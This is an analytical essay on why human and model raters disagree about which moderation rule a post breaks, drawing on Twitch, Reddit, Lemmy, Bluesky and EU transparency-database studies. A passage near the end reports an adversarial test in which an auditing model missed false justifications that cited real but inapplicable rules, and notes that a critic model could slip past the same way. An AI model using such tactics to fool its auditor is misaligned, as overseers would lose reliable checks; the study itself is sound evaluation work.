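Some comments make sense only to someone who knows the channel. One streamer had told moderators to ban anyone who typed "Gamba", a slang word for gambling. In some chats, viewers type a command that gets them timed out in exchange for points, so a timeout there doesn't necessarily mean that anyone objected to the comment. The annotators reported that 296 comments (6.6%) required knowledge about the streamer or the platform.

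Of the comments on which the three annotators had no category in common, 92% were ones that one or two of them had labeled incivility, the catch-all category. At the last stage, 1,136 comments had no common category. If the same percentage applies there, the annotators disagreed purely among specific rules on only about 90 comments, or 2% of the data.

A quarter of the comments had no category that all three annotators chose. This happened far more often because at least one annotator thought no specific rule fitted than because annotators confused one specific rule with another. A "no rules broken" option would show how many of those who thought no specific rule fitted saw no offence. PluRule, a Reddit benchmark used in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), gives models that option.

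### How disagreement disappears from the final labels

A majority vote gave 4,482 of the 4,583 Twitch comments a final label. The annotators' answers behind those labels were quite different:

| Answers behind the final label | Comments | Share of labelled comments |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical lists | 1,864 | 42% |
| A category shared by all three, but different lists | 1,583 | 35% |
| A category shared by only two | 1,035 | 23% |

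Suppose two annotators see nothing wrong with a removed comment but choose incivility, while the third recognises a slang insult and chooses harassment. The majority label is incivility. If only two recognise the insult, the label is harassment, the same as for an insult that everyone understood. Anyone who receives only the final labels can't tell these comments from the obvious ones.

The final counts also seem to have lost the extra labels on comments with several violations. The category totals add up to exactly 4,482, so each comment is counted only once. Yet all three annotators had given the same list of several rules for about 37 comments, and a vote that kept every category with two votes would have given these comments more than one label. Some further step probably reduced them to one label each, possibly the "heuristic rules" that Moon and colleagues say they combined with the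 vote. A critic trained on such labels would learn to cite one rule per comment, even though the annotators could cite several.

Other researchers remove disputed items. For *HateModerate*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had computer science students search for posts that matched each of Facebook's 41 hate speech guidelines. Other students then checked whether each post matched the guideline it had been found for. They agreed 89.6% of the time, but alpha was only 0.52. These figures imply that roughly 88% of the answers were "match", so the students would often have agreed by chance.

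Zheng and colleagues then deleted every example that any checker had rejected. The remaining examples are probably good illustrations of their guidelines, but a model can't learn from them where people disagree. Some of the remaining examples also passed only a weak test, since the number of checkers ranged from one to seven.

The same dataset also understates how often posts break several guidelines. It contains 4,796 matches between hateful posts and guidelines but only 4,535 different posts, so some posts fall under more than one guideline. But the students searched for posts one guideline at a time, so a post received a second guideline only if another search also found it.

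A smaller Reddit study, *Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023), used a similar filter. Three annotators labeled which rule each of 145 removed comments from a forum about stocks had violated, choosing one of five options, including "not sure". The researchers dropped that option and another that annotators rarely chose, then kept the comments with the most agreement. This left 111 comments in three categories: incivility, missing context, and spam or self-promotion. A simple classifier trained on these comments reached an AUC of 0.92, but that score does not cover the 34 excluded comments, which would have been the hardest to label.

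### Agreement on Bluesky posts

The social network Bluesky publishes both its posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) used this data in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* to build ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts that includes some the platform had not moderated. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each post was safe and which of Bluesky's harm labels applied. They first practised on 100 posts and wrote down how to handle difficult cases.

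| Type of post (1,000 of each) | Disagreements | Finally judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31 | 27 |
| Similar to moderated posts, but not labelled by Bluesky | 120 | 346 |
| Labelled by Bluesky | 163 | 837 |
| From verified organisations | 0 | 0 |

The two researchers disagreed on 314 of 4,000 posts (7.9%), and Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.813. Among the random posts, the researchers disagreed on more posts than they eventually judged to be violations.

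The 314 disagreements were probably about whether a post was safe, not which label it deserved. In the whole benchmark, 30.25% of posts ended up labeled unsafe. If both researchers had used "unsafe" at that rate, they would have disagreed by chance on 42.2% of posts. With the observed disagreement of 7.85%, kappa would be 1 − 7.85/42.2, or 0.814, which almost exactly matches the published value. The benchmark's high kappa therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that people agree on which rule a post broke, although the match doesn't prove that none of the disagreements were about labels.

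Combining easy and difficult posts also raises the overall kappa. The same calculation for each group gives about 0.41 for random posts, 0.73 for posts similar to moderated ones, and 0.40 for posts that Bluesky had labelled. These figures are approximate because they use the final rates of unsafe posts, and each researcher's initial rates could have been different. But they suggest that agreement on the posts moderators deal with was much weaker than 0.81 implies.

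Most of the disagreements involved rudeness, intolerance or threats. Bluesky leaves these labels to human moderators and uses software to assign the six labels for sexual content, nudity, graphic images and self-harm. The researchers judged each post without the conversation around it, which makes rudeness especially hard to assess because a reply that looks hostile may be a joke between friends. The Twitch results suggest that seeing the thread would help, although it could also reveal more violations.

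Majumdar and colleagues tested disagreement over rules more directly when they compared two AI models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. They gave both models Bluesky's full policy and had them label posts that the platform had moderated. Where the labels differed, two of the researchers separately judged which model had made the better decision and which had cited better support from the policy, choosing either model, both or neither. Agreement between the two researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.27 on the decisions and 0.25 on the policy support.

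One of the disputed posts was a crude sexual insult that mentioned Christ. Gemma 4 labelled it intolerant because it targeted Christians, and Qwen3.5 labelled it rude because of its language. One researcher accepted both answers, while the other preferred Gemma 4's. The post could easily break both rules, in which case both models were right.

Some kinds of dispute were easier to settle than others. When Gemma 4 labelled a post "sexual" and Qwen3.5 labelled it "porn", the researchers preferred Gemma 4's decision in 89% of cases. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, the researchers agreed on which model had the better policy support in 60% of cases, but on which made the better decision in only 40%. Two capable models had disagreed on all of these posts, so people would probably agree more often on a typical moderated post.

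### Reasons reconstructed afterwards

Annotators who explain a removed post are inferring a reason that the original moderator may not have had. Chat in the Twitch channels ran at about 316 messages a minute, so moderators had to act quickly. They may have recognised a user who had caused trouble the day before, or reacted to one word without considering any rule. The annotators had more time but knew less about the channel, so all three could agree on a sensible reason that was not the moderator's reason for the ban.

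Two extra minutes of chat make it easier for annotators to find the moderator's reason, but also easier to find a different one that seems just as convincing. The drop in unexplained comments from 32.9% to 7.5% therefore shows that annotators could usually find a reason, but only suggests that it was the right one. Annotators also chose from categories combined from many channels, so they could cite a rule that the comment's channel didn't have.

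A Bluesky label may have no human reason behind it for annotators to identify. The platform's software labels a post as porn, for example, when an image classifier's score for sexual activity reaches 0.90. The researchers finally judged that 16.3% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe. Some of those posts may have been labelled only because a score was slightly above a threshold.

How much this matters depends on what the label is for. A critic that identifies which rules a text breaks needs a correct reading of the text and the policy, and the moderator's private motive is largely irrelevant. The motive matters a great deal if the label is used to explain to a user why a platform removed their post, because a plausible reason other than the moderator's could mislead the user.

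Researchers have often had no record of why a post was removed. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, 2019) describes more than two million removed comments that came without this information. The researchers later labelled over 40,000 of them by the type of norm they violated. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2021) uses only removals where a moderator had publicly cited a rule's number or quoted its text. Hiding those citations and asking annotators to name the rules would show how often they choose the rule the moderator cited.

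## What working moderators' records show about the reasons for removal

Some platforms log every removal, with the moderator who made it and sometimes the reason. When the reason is logged, nobody has to guess why the post was removed, but the logs show disagreement only when a second moderator acts on the same post.

### Disputes between Reddit moderators

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studies the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities that chose to publish them. The logs cover the five years up to November 2022 and contain 4.27 million approval or removal decisions on 3.7 million comments. Human volunteers made 56% of the decisions and bots made the rest. Most of the communities discuss politics or other contentious subjects, so disputes may be more common there than on Reddit as a whole.

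A case counts as disputed if at least two moderators took conflicting actions on the same comment. For example, a bot removes a comment, a volunteer restores it, and a second volunteer removes it again. Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as the correct outcome.

This definition covers only disputes over whether to remove a comment, so none of the study's figures measures disagreement over which rule a comment broke. Two moderators who remove the same comment under different rules are counted as agreeing because they took the same action.

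Alipour and colleagues found that 13.54% of moderators' actions were disputed, which they report as one case in seven. Every disputed case contains at least two actions, so the 578,251 disputed actions belong to at most about 289,000 comments, or roughly one in thirteen. The other comments aren't necessarily clear-cut, since "undisputed" means only that no other moderator reversed the decision, and many may have had a single reviewer.

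In many of the disputes, a human was correcting a bot. A bot acted first and a human last in 87% of the disputed sequences, and in 93% of those the bot removed the comment and a human approved it immediately afterwards. One bot applied a ban on transgender topics to a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter matched the letters "tren". Only 8% of the disputed sequences began and ended with a human.

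Elsewhere in the study, though, cases without any bot make up 54% of the disputed total. If both figures described the same set of cases, each dispute among humans would have to average nearly 28 actions, which is hard to believe. At least one figure probably measures something different, so the share of disputes between people remains uncertain.

When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experts correct less experienced colleagues. But the moderators' joining dates span more than a decade, so 51 days is a small difference, and senior moderators may simply have more authority to overrule others. The last action shows whose decision stood, but it doesn't establish who read the rule correctly.

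### The rules behind the disputes

Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or 16%, had an interpretable reason for any moderation action. The share for removals alone could be higher, because a moderator has less need to explain an approval. Alipour and colleagues grouped the 29,000 different reasons into 472 clusters and assigned each cluster to rule categories by hand. They left out comments that were in the log only because moderators had reviewed a whole thread.

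Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, so the odds of a dispute were about twice as high for trolling as for the average case. Hate speech, harassment, suicide and brigading (users of one community arriving together to manipulate discussions in another) were also more common among disputed cases. Rules on formatting and links rarely led to disputes.

People may disagree most about rules that require them to judge intent, but bad filters would produce much the same pattern. If a bot removes harmless comments as hate speech and volunteers restore them, hate speech will look like a disputed category even if the volunteers all agree about what it is. Separate figures for disputes among humans would help distinguish these explanations.

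### How well models predicted the outcome

Alipour and colleagues tested whether language models could predict moderators' final decisions, using 1,000 cases from each community, half of them disputed. Six models received each comment with the community's name, description and rules, and classified it as one to approve or remove. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a model's accuracy at finding removals and at finding approvals. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when the two outcomes are equally common.

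| Type of case | Range across six models | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.58–0.61 | 0.61 |
| Undisputed, with a bot | 0.38–0.51 | 0.51 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.39–0.52 | 0.51 |
| Disputed, with a bot | 0.56–0.60 | 0.59 |

The best models did about as well as chance on disputes among humans and not much better on uncontested decisions, so the comment and the written rules were a poor guide to what moderators did in either case. All six models were small or old by late-2026 standards.

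Alipour and colleagues also measured how much the text of each comment revealed about its outcome. They trained a classifier on the comments and calculated

PVI = log₂ *p*(outcome | text) − log₂ *p*(outcome)

Pointwise V-information (PVI) compares the classifier's probability for the actual outcome, after it has read the comment, with the overall frequency of that outcome. When removals and approvals are equally common, a comment scores 1 if the classifier is certain of the right outcome, 0 if the text doesn't help, and less than 0 if the text is misleading. Moderators disputed and finally removed the comment "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". Its PVI was −2.9, which means the classifier gave removal a probability of about 7%.

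Decisions that humans disputed generally had a lower PVI than those they didn't. Alipour and colleagues conclude that the disputed cases are inherently harder and that more capable models may not be enough. But PVI depends on the classifier's input, and neither the classifier nor the language models were given the surrounding thread or the user's history, without which trolling and brigading are difficult to recognise. The Twitch annotators found a reason for many more removals once they had the chat log, so part of the difficulty probably comes from missing context.

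The prompts also let a model include the number of the rule it identified as broken. Alipour and colleagues scored only the decisions, so their results give no evidence about rule attribution.

### Cited rules on Lemmy

Lemmy is a volunteer-run alternative to Reddit. Anyone can download its moderation logs, which show each removal and any reason the moderator gave. *Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) used these logs to collect 19,016 removed comments and 21,518 comments that moderators had left up, from 413 communities.

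The researchers used GPT-4o to extract a list of rules from each community's description as it stood when the moderator acted. A manual check of 100 lists found an accuracy of 86.9%. A moderator may cite a rule only by number, so if GPT-4o misses a rule or splits one in two, "Rule 6" may refer to the wrong text.

Rule numbers account for 80% of the matches between reasons and rules. For the rest, Samory and colleagues used a language model to compare the moderator's reason with each rule, and accepted a match when the similarity exceeded 0.85. They checked 50 of these matches and found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

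Samory and colleagues kept only comments with a removal reason that they could match to a rule, so their dataset can't show how often moderators give no reason, a vague one or several. Moderators who habitually type a rule number will therefore appear in it often, but a removal with the note "take a break" probably won't. The researchers also excluded comments that a moderator later restored, so the dataset omits removals that colleagues are known to have rejected.

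The researchers used the data to train ModQ, a model that takes a comment and the community's full list of rules as input. The better of its two versions, ModQ-Select, scores every rule and selects the highest-scoring one. It distinguished removed comments from the others with a macro-F1 of about 0.87. For individual rule categories, its macro-F1 ranged from 0.76 for formatting to 0.97 for doxxing (publishing someone's private information).

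These results are weaker evidence about rule attribution than they seem. According to the log, more than half of the comments broke no rule, so each score reflects both noticing a violation and identifying its category. The categories also overlap heavily. The published counts total 51,459 category labels for 19,016 removed comments, or 2.7 per comment, although each comment is matched to one rule. If a community has separate rules against insults and personal attacks, and both count as incivility, ModQ can choose the wrong rule and still get full credit for that category.

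A much simpler program also came fairly close. Samory and colleagues trained a classifier for each community using the words in the comments but not the rules. ModQ-Select scored between 0.02 and 0.10 higher in every category, and some of that lead must come from ModQ's better language processing. ModQ scored lower on communities or rules that were not in its training data, where using the rules should help most, although it generally still outperformed earlier models.

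The model's most common mistake was to treat a removed comment as acceptable. It also confused formatting rules with content rules, and general rules of conduct with rules on incivility. Some of these apparent errors may be correct, because a comment can break more than one rule but is scored against only the one cited.

### Statements of reasons on large platforms

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a company that restricts a user's content to send the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground and an explanation of why the content falls under it. Online platforms also send a version to a public database run by the European Commission. The database leaves out the content to protect privacy, so outsiders can study the grounds but can't check whether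 they apply to the content.

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms based 99.8% of them on their own terms of service and 0.2% on the law. Facebook cited a violation of section 3.2 of its terms for every terms-of-service decision. TikTok was often more specific, but it gave the ground as "Community Guidelines", the name of its whole rulebook, in 26% of its terms-of-service statements. The required field for the facts of the case was no more informative. Google Shopping, which sent more than half of all the statements, filled this field with the same standard text in 99.5% of its own.

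Platforms must also choose a category for each decision, and they may add others. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 353 million statements from eight social media platforms during the database's first 100 days. Only Pinterest and X added a category, and they did so in fewer than 0.04% of their statements. By contrast, at least one Twitch annotator cited several rules for 35% or more of the comments. Some gap is expected, because the Commission's categories are broader than Twitch rules and posts should fall under several of them less often. But a gap this wide suggests that platforms mostly stopped once they had filled in the compulsory field.

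The categories also overlap, so more than one can be correct for the same removal. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the catch-all category, for other violations of a platform's terms, has subcategories for nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods. More specific categories cover much of the same content. Any breach of a platform's rules is also a breach of its terms, so a platform can accurately choose either the specific category or the catch-all.

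To see how far the overlap extends, Ranucci and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort passages from the terms of 31 services into the Commission's categories. The catch-all made up 21.4% of the model's labels, often alongside a specific category. This result adds little to the evidence from the menu itself, because only 30% of the model's labels for specific categories matched those of the single human annotator. The 99.8% from Kaushal and colleagues covers decisions based on a platform's terms instead of the law. Ranucci and colleagues describe it as use of the catch-all category, but a decision based on a platform's terms can still have a specific category such as violence.

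The Commission has since standardised platforms' periodic reports and adjusted the database to match. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 and found that platforms still filled them in differently. When content breaks both the law and their own policies, LinkedIn and Pinterest report only the policy violation. Snapchat, the only platform that systematically records both, did so in 28.9% of the decisions it based on its terms.

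X recorded all its decisions as illegal content in the database's first 100 days, but in its report for late 2025 it states that it doesn't use illegality as a basis for action it takes on its own initiative. This is more likely to reflect a change in how the company classifies its decisions than a complete change in what its users post. A model trained to predict the ground for each decision would have learned opposite answers from the two periods.

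### Why a logged reason is a weak training label

A moderator needs only one valid reason to remove a post, and a form with one required field doesn't prompt them to look for a second. The log may therefore list only some of the rules the post violated.

Training a model on moderation logs can turn an incomplete reason for removal into a false one. ModQ-Select learns from pairs of a comment and a rule, with the cited rule marked as correct and all the others as incorrect. Lemmy comments come with an average of six rules, so a typical removal gives the model one positive example and five negative ones. If a comment insults another user and advertises a shop, and the moderator cites only the rule against advertising, the model learns that the comment doesn't break the rule against insults. This can happen without any mistake by the moderator, since citing either rule would have been defensible.

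Bots add a different kind of error, because the reason they log is the filter that matched, not a reading of the comment. Samory and colleagues exclude restored comments, which removes the bot mistakes that a human noticed. If nobody had reviewed the comment containing "entrenched", it would have stayed in the log as a violation of the ban on transgender topics.

Rules also change after moderators cite them. If a community adds a rule at the top of its list, every later rule gets a new number, and old citations no longer match the current list. Saving the rules as they stood at each removal avoids this problem on Lemmy, but Samory and colleagues couldn't retrieve all the rules for the Reddit data they also used. They rebuilt each community's list from the rules that moderators cited in the dataset. A rule that nobody cited is missing from that list, so a model can't learn to apply it, even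 if many comments broke it.

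## Tests that rewrite the policy or accept more than one defensible ruling

When raters cite different rules for the same post, the cause may lie in the raters or in the policy. One way to find out is to rewrite the policy, keep the posts and raters the same, and see whether the disagreement shrinks. There are three main views on what this test should find. Two engineers at Cisco think short definitions cause most of the disagreement and longer ones can remove it. Two researchers at Reddit think a policy often permits more than one decision, so raters who disagree may both be right. Legal theorists have argued since the 1960s that any rule in ordinary words leaves some cases open, however careful the drafting.

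### Definitions hundreds of lines long

Moderation categories often have definitions of one or two sentences. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, argue that raters and models fill the gaps with their own assumptions. They replaced each short definition with a long document called a constitution. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and it includes exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. Raters label separately, yes or no, whether the user tried to cause or obtain harm and whether harmful material appeared in the conversation.

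Berlin and Swanda looked for gaps in a draft policy by having language models from different companies apply it to real conversations. When the models disagreed, an AI tool traced the disagreement to a passage in the draft and proposed an amendment, which a person accepted, changed or rejected.

They tested the finished documents on WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, which they hadn't used for drafting. For each category they took 200 conversations that their detection system had flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless. Six models labelled every conversation twice, once with a paragraph Berlin and Swanda had written and once with the full constitution. The researchers then weighted the results to match ordinary traffic, where harmful conversations are rare.

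The headline result, a 57-fold drop in disagreement, comes from the first row of this table. The other rows show how much the effect varied.

| Model compared with Claude Opus 4.6 | Judgement | Disagreements per 1,000, paragraph | Disagreements per 1,000, constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Non-violent crime, intent | 10.1 | 1.6 |
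| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Across all 30 published comparisons with Opus, the median reduction is about fivefold. The reduction is smallest for hate speech, probably because a sentence about protected characteristics already settles most cases.

The weighting also affects what the 57-fold figure means. Suspected harassment makes up 0.88% of traffic, so a disagreement on one of the 200 suspected conversations adds only 0.044 to the rate per 1,000, while a disagreement on one of the 1,000 others adds about 0.99. A rate of 0.4 therefore means GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus still disagreed on about nine of the suspected conversations and on none of the others. The suspected conversations can add at most 8.8 to the rate, so the paragraph's 22.9 must include at least 15 disagreements on conversations the detection system classified as harmless.

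Most of the improvement therefore came from models no longer flagging harmless conversations. This helps a company whose customers complain about false alarms, but it is weaker evidence that long definitions settle hard cases. Narrow definitions also leave less to disagree about. The harassment constitution allows a flag only when all three elements are "unambiguously present". In the extreme case, a definition that counted nothing as harassment would eliminate disagreement.

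The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times under the constitutions. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disputes by hand and found that in most of them the models had cited real but different provisions. For example, one provision treats slurs as hateful and another exempts educational discussion. This is the same problem as two raters citing different rules, so some of the disagreement had moved from what a word means to which provision applies.

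### Three models against three people

Berlin and Swanda also gave the constitutions to people. Four annotators labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the researchers compared three of the annotators with three models that had read the same text. The figures are for intent:

| Category | Split votes per 1,000, three people | Split votes per 1,000, three models |
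|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For harassment and hate speech, the gap is only a few conversations. For non-violent crime, the people split on 118 conversations and the models on about 33, but piracy may explain most of the difference. The constitution counts piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators didn't flag it in about 100 requests, such as how to download a copyrighted film. If the one who did was among the three in the comparison, these requests account for most of the 118. A one-line reminder about piracy might have closed much of the gap.

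Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models. They found that annotators often marked one category and left a related one blank, for instance marking financial harm but not non-violent crime. This is good evidence that annotators can leave a category blank because they think another one already covers the harm. The models labelled each category in a separate prompt, so their task never involved choosing between categories. Part of the models' advantage may therefore come from the task format, which researchers could test by giving people one category at a time.

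The main objection to using agreement between models as a measure of quality is that models can agree on a wrong reading. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. Labels produced under it missed 26 HarmBench conversations that people considered harassment, 17 of which were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. All four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Models that followed this text faithfully would have agreed with one another but contradicted the human annotators.

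Revising the constitution helped, but labels under a later version still missed 48% of the conversations that people considered harassment. Some of those labels may be correct, since people had also flagged threats with no identifiable target, which the constitution excludes. Agreement among the models can't show which labels are correct and which are errors. Outsiders can't check the labels against the constitutions because Berlin and Swanda haven't released them, and they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour.

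### When the rules support either decision

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, defend broad rules, arguing that very specific policies create loopholes while general ones let moderators handle unforeseen situations. If the rules allow a post to stay up or come down, scoring a model on agreement with the moderator penalises it for choosing the other valid option. They propose checking instead whether the rules support the decision.

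An auditing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, does the checking. It receives the post, Reddit's rules, the community's rules, earlier decisions and a proposed decision to remove or approve. It then writes five things in a fixed order:

1. the reasoning that leads from the rules to the decision
2. the rule that the decision relies on
3. how much weight earlier decisions carry
4. whether the rules could also support the opposite decision
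5. a verdict that the decision is robustly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible

The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions with either of the two defensible verdicts. The Ambiguity Index is the share with a "yes" at step 4.

In a random sample of 26,902 decisions by a moderation model, the Defensibility Index was 92.3% and the Ambiguity Index was 18.3%. The model's F1 score against the moderators' decisions was 45.7%. These F1 and Defensibility Index scores aren't directly comparable, because F1 ignores posts that the model and the moderators both approved, while the Defensibility Index counts them. O'Herlihy and Català nevertheless treat the 46.6-point gap between them as the penalty that agreement metrics impose. A second sample, with more contested cases, allows a fairer comparison. The model and the moderators agreed on 66% of its decisions (they disagreed on 6,760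 of 19,899), and the Defensibility Index was 87.3%, so the gap is 21 points instead of the published 33.

The auditor considered the model's decision defensible in 5,449 of those 6,760 disputes (80.6%). In some of these, the rules supported both sides, and in others the moderator enforced an unwritten norm. Only the first kind supports the claim that two rulings can follow from one policy. In the second kind, the written policy is incomplete and the community should probably add the missing rule.

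The Ambiguity Index also combines errors with ambiguities. In repeat audits of the random sample, the auditor answered "yes" at step 4 for 86% to 90% of the decisions that it called indefensible. This is unsurprising, since when no rule supports approving a post, the rules probably support removing it. These errors make up about three in ten of the cases that the index counts.

The clearest evidence about wording comes from r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer community that publishes its rules at three levels of detail. O'Herlihy and Català had the auditor assess the same 37,286 decisions against each version.

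| Version of the rules | Ambiguity Index | Defensibility Index |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 18.2% | 97.4% |
| Titles with short descriptions | 8.8% | 98.0% |
| Full text with exceptions and examples | 7.4% | 98.1% |

Only the text changed, so the policy's wording must have caused much of the ambiguity that the auditor reported. This supports fuller definitions, but a brief description produced most of the improvement. For removals, ambiguity fell from 32.0% to 10.2% once the auditor had the descriptions, and the full text did not reduce it further.

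None of these results measures agreement on which rule a post broke. The auditor names a rule at step 2, but O'Herlihy and Català don't compare it with the rule the moderator had in mind. Two decisions to remove a post count as equally defensible even if they rely on different rules.

### Who checks the auditing model

O'Herlihy and Català also built a score that estimates how stable an audit is without running it again. It uses the probabilities that the auditing model assigned to its words as it wrote them:

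*S* = exp(0.629 ln *p* − 0.011*H* − 0.360*q*)

Here *p* is the probability of the verdict that the auditor found most likely, *H* measures its uncertainty about the weight of earlier decisions, and *q* is the probability that it answers "yes" at step 4. If *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.1, *S* is about 0.93. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.8, it drops to about 0.54. (Both examples ignore *H*, which has almost no effect.)

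*S* rises with the auditor's confidence in any verdict, including "indefensible", so it shouldn't be read as the probability that a decision is defensible, which is how O'Herlihy and Català treat it. When the auditor is certain that a decision is indefensible and that the rules support the opposite, *p* and *q* are both 1 and *S* is still 0.70. The published averages fit this, at about 0.71 for indefensible decisions and 0.90 for defensible ones. The score may still be useful for ranking decisions. The researchers also fitted its weights to the auditor's own verdicts, so at best it predicts what the auditor will conclude.

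An independent check therefore has to come from people. In a survey, 121 respondents rated how defensible 30 decisions were, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. This is encouraging, but 30 decisions are too few to show which kinds of rule the auditor misreads.

Other results are less reassuring. In one calibration exercise, the same model made the decisions and audited them, so the audit may have been biased towards the model's own reasoning. When O'Herlihy and Català audited 100 mostly contested cases 1,000 times each, the auditor was inconsistent on 44, labelling the same decision indefensible in 10% to 90% of runs.

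They also tried to deceive the system with 77 decisions that had false justifications. The main reported result is that it caught 54, but a later breakdown lists 39 that it missed, which would mean it caught only 38. The decisions it missed cited real rules but applied them to posts outside those rules' scope. A critic that cites a real but irrelevant rule would be hard to catch for the same reason.

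O'Herlihy and Català reply that an auditor with fixed preferences would have given the same answers for all three versions of the AskReddit rules. That is a good argument that the auditor uses the text, but it doesn't show that the auditor reads the text as moderators do.

### Words that leave some cases open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the rule "no vehicles in the park" to explain why careful drafting doesn't prevent every dispute. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts, the rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank that serves as a war memorial. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) explains Hart's view that people who write rules can't foresee every situation and haven't decided in advance what they would want in all of them. In the unclear cases, a judge has to make a new choice.

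Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought judges had less freedom than this. In his view, a judge should look for the reading that fits earlier decisions and shows the law in its best moral light. Applied to content moderation, Hart's account implies that two raters who disagree about a borderline post may both have read the policy correctly. Dworkin's implies that one answer is better, but raters often don't know enough about the policy's purpose and past rulings to find it.

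Vague wording can also be deliberate. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that legislators use words such as "reasonable" to let courts decide case by case. A platform that does the same has to accept some disagreement among its raters or appoint someone whose rulings bind them. Berlin and Swanda turn each dispute they investigate into a permanent ruling, which is close to how Hart expected precedent to fill in a rule, though he would have rejected the hope of ever completing the process.

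Open wording doesn't justify every disagreement, though. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied people who chose the better of two chatbot replies. Annotators need discretion when principles conflict or none of them decides the matter. But *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses these results, reports that the annotators also disagreed when all the relevant principles favoured the same reply. It suggests that they had misread or ignored the principles.

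### Rules for reading the rules

Courts limit disagreement partly by following conventions for reading statutes. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether similar conventions help language models. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude and had five openly available models judge whether chatbot replies complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. One of the five most disputed rules was to "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue", which closely resembles the Sparrow rule that the headache reply breaks.

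He and colleagues then tested 12 reading strategies on these five rules, telling all the models to use the same strategy each time. One was to read the words narrowly, another was to read them broadly in light of their purpose, and the other ten came from more specific legal conventions. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the models had no strategy. Many strategies helped with the rule about assumptions, but only a few helped with a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

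A shared strategy makes verdicts more consistent, but it also changes some of them. "At your age" might pass under a narrow reading because it states no particular age, but a broad reading would count it as an unsupported assumption. Choosing the strategy therefore partly decides what the policy prohibits, so a developer should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to whichever model judges the output.

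He and colleagues also tried rewriting rules automatically. One model proposed new wordings, another judged conversations under each wording using all 12 strategies, and the system looked for wordings that produced the least disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. If one reading differs from the other 11 on every conversation, the average is 0.41. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033, and it also fell substantially for the other four rules in this test.

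Some of that consistency came from changing what the rule requires. One rule originally required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the revision required it to "not promote or condone" them. Read literally, the original is broken by a pancake recipe, which doesn't oppose torture, but the revision isn't. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, and the revision is probably closer to what the drafters wanted. Still, He and colleagues acknowledge that lower disagreement doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its writer's intent. Their 12 readers were one model given 12 instructions, so the test doesn't show that people would agree more.

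### Disagreement before anyone sees a post

The experts behind *RuleSafe-VL* disagreed about the parts of moderation policies, which is a disagreement about how to read a policy rather than how to apply it. The benchmark breaks policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 atomic rules, each a single condition that a reviewer can check, and records 92 relations between them. One rule may override another, have to hold before another applies, or shift the point at which another takes effect, as when graphic content gets a warning label instead of being removed. Other rules apply independently.

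These distinctions affect which violations raters record. For example, a policy might ban graphic violence and then add a sentence about posts that raise awareness. Two raters can agree on everything in a news photograph of an injured person and still record different violations. A rater who thinks the added sentence overrides the ban will record none, while a rater who thinks it only changes the penalty from removal to a warning label will record one.

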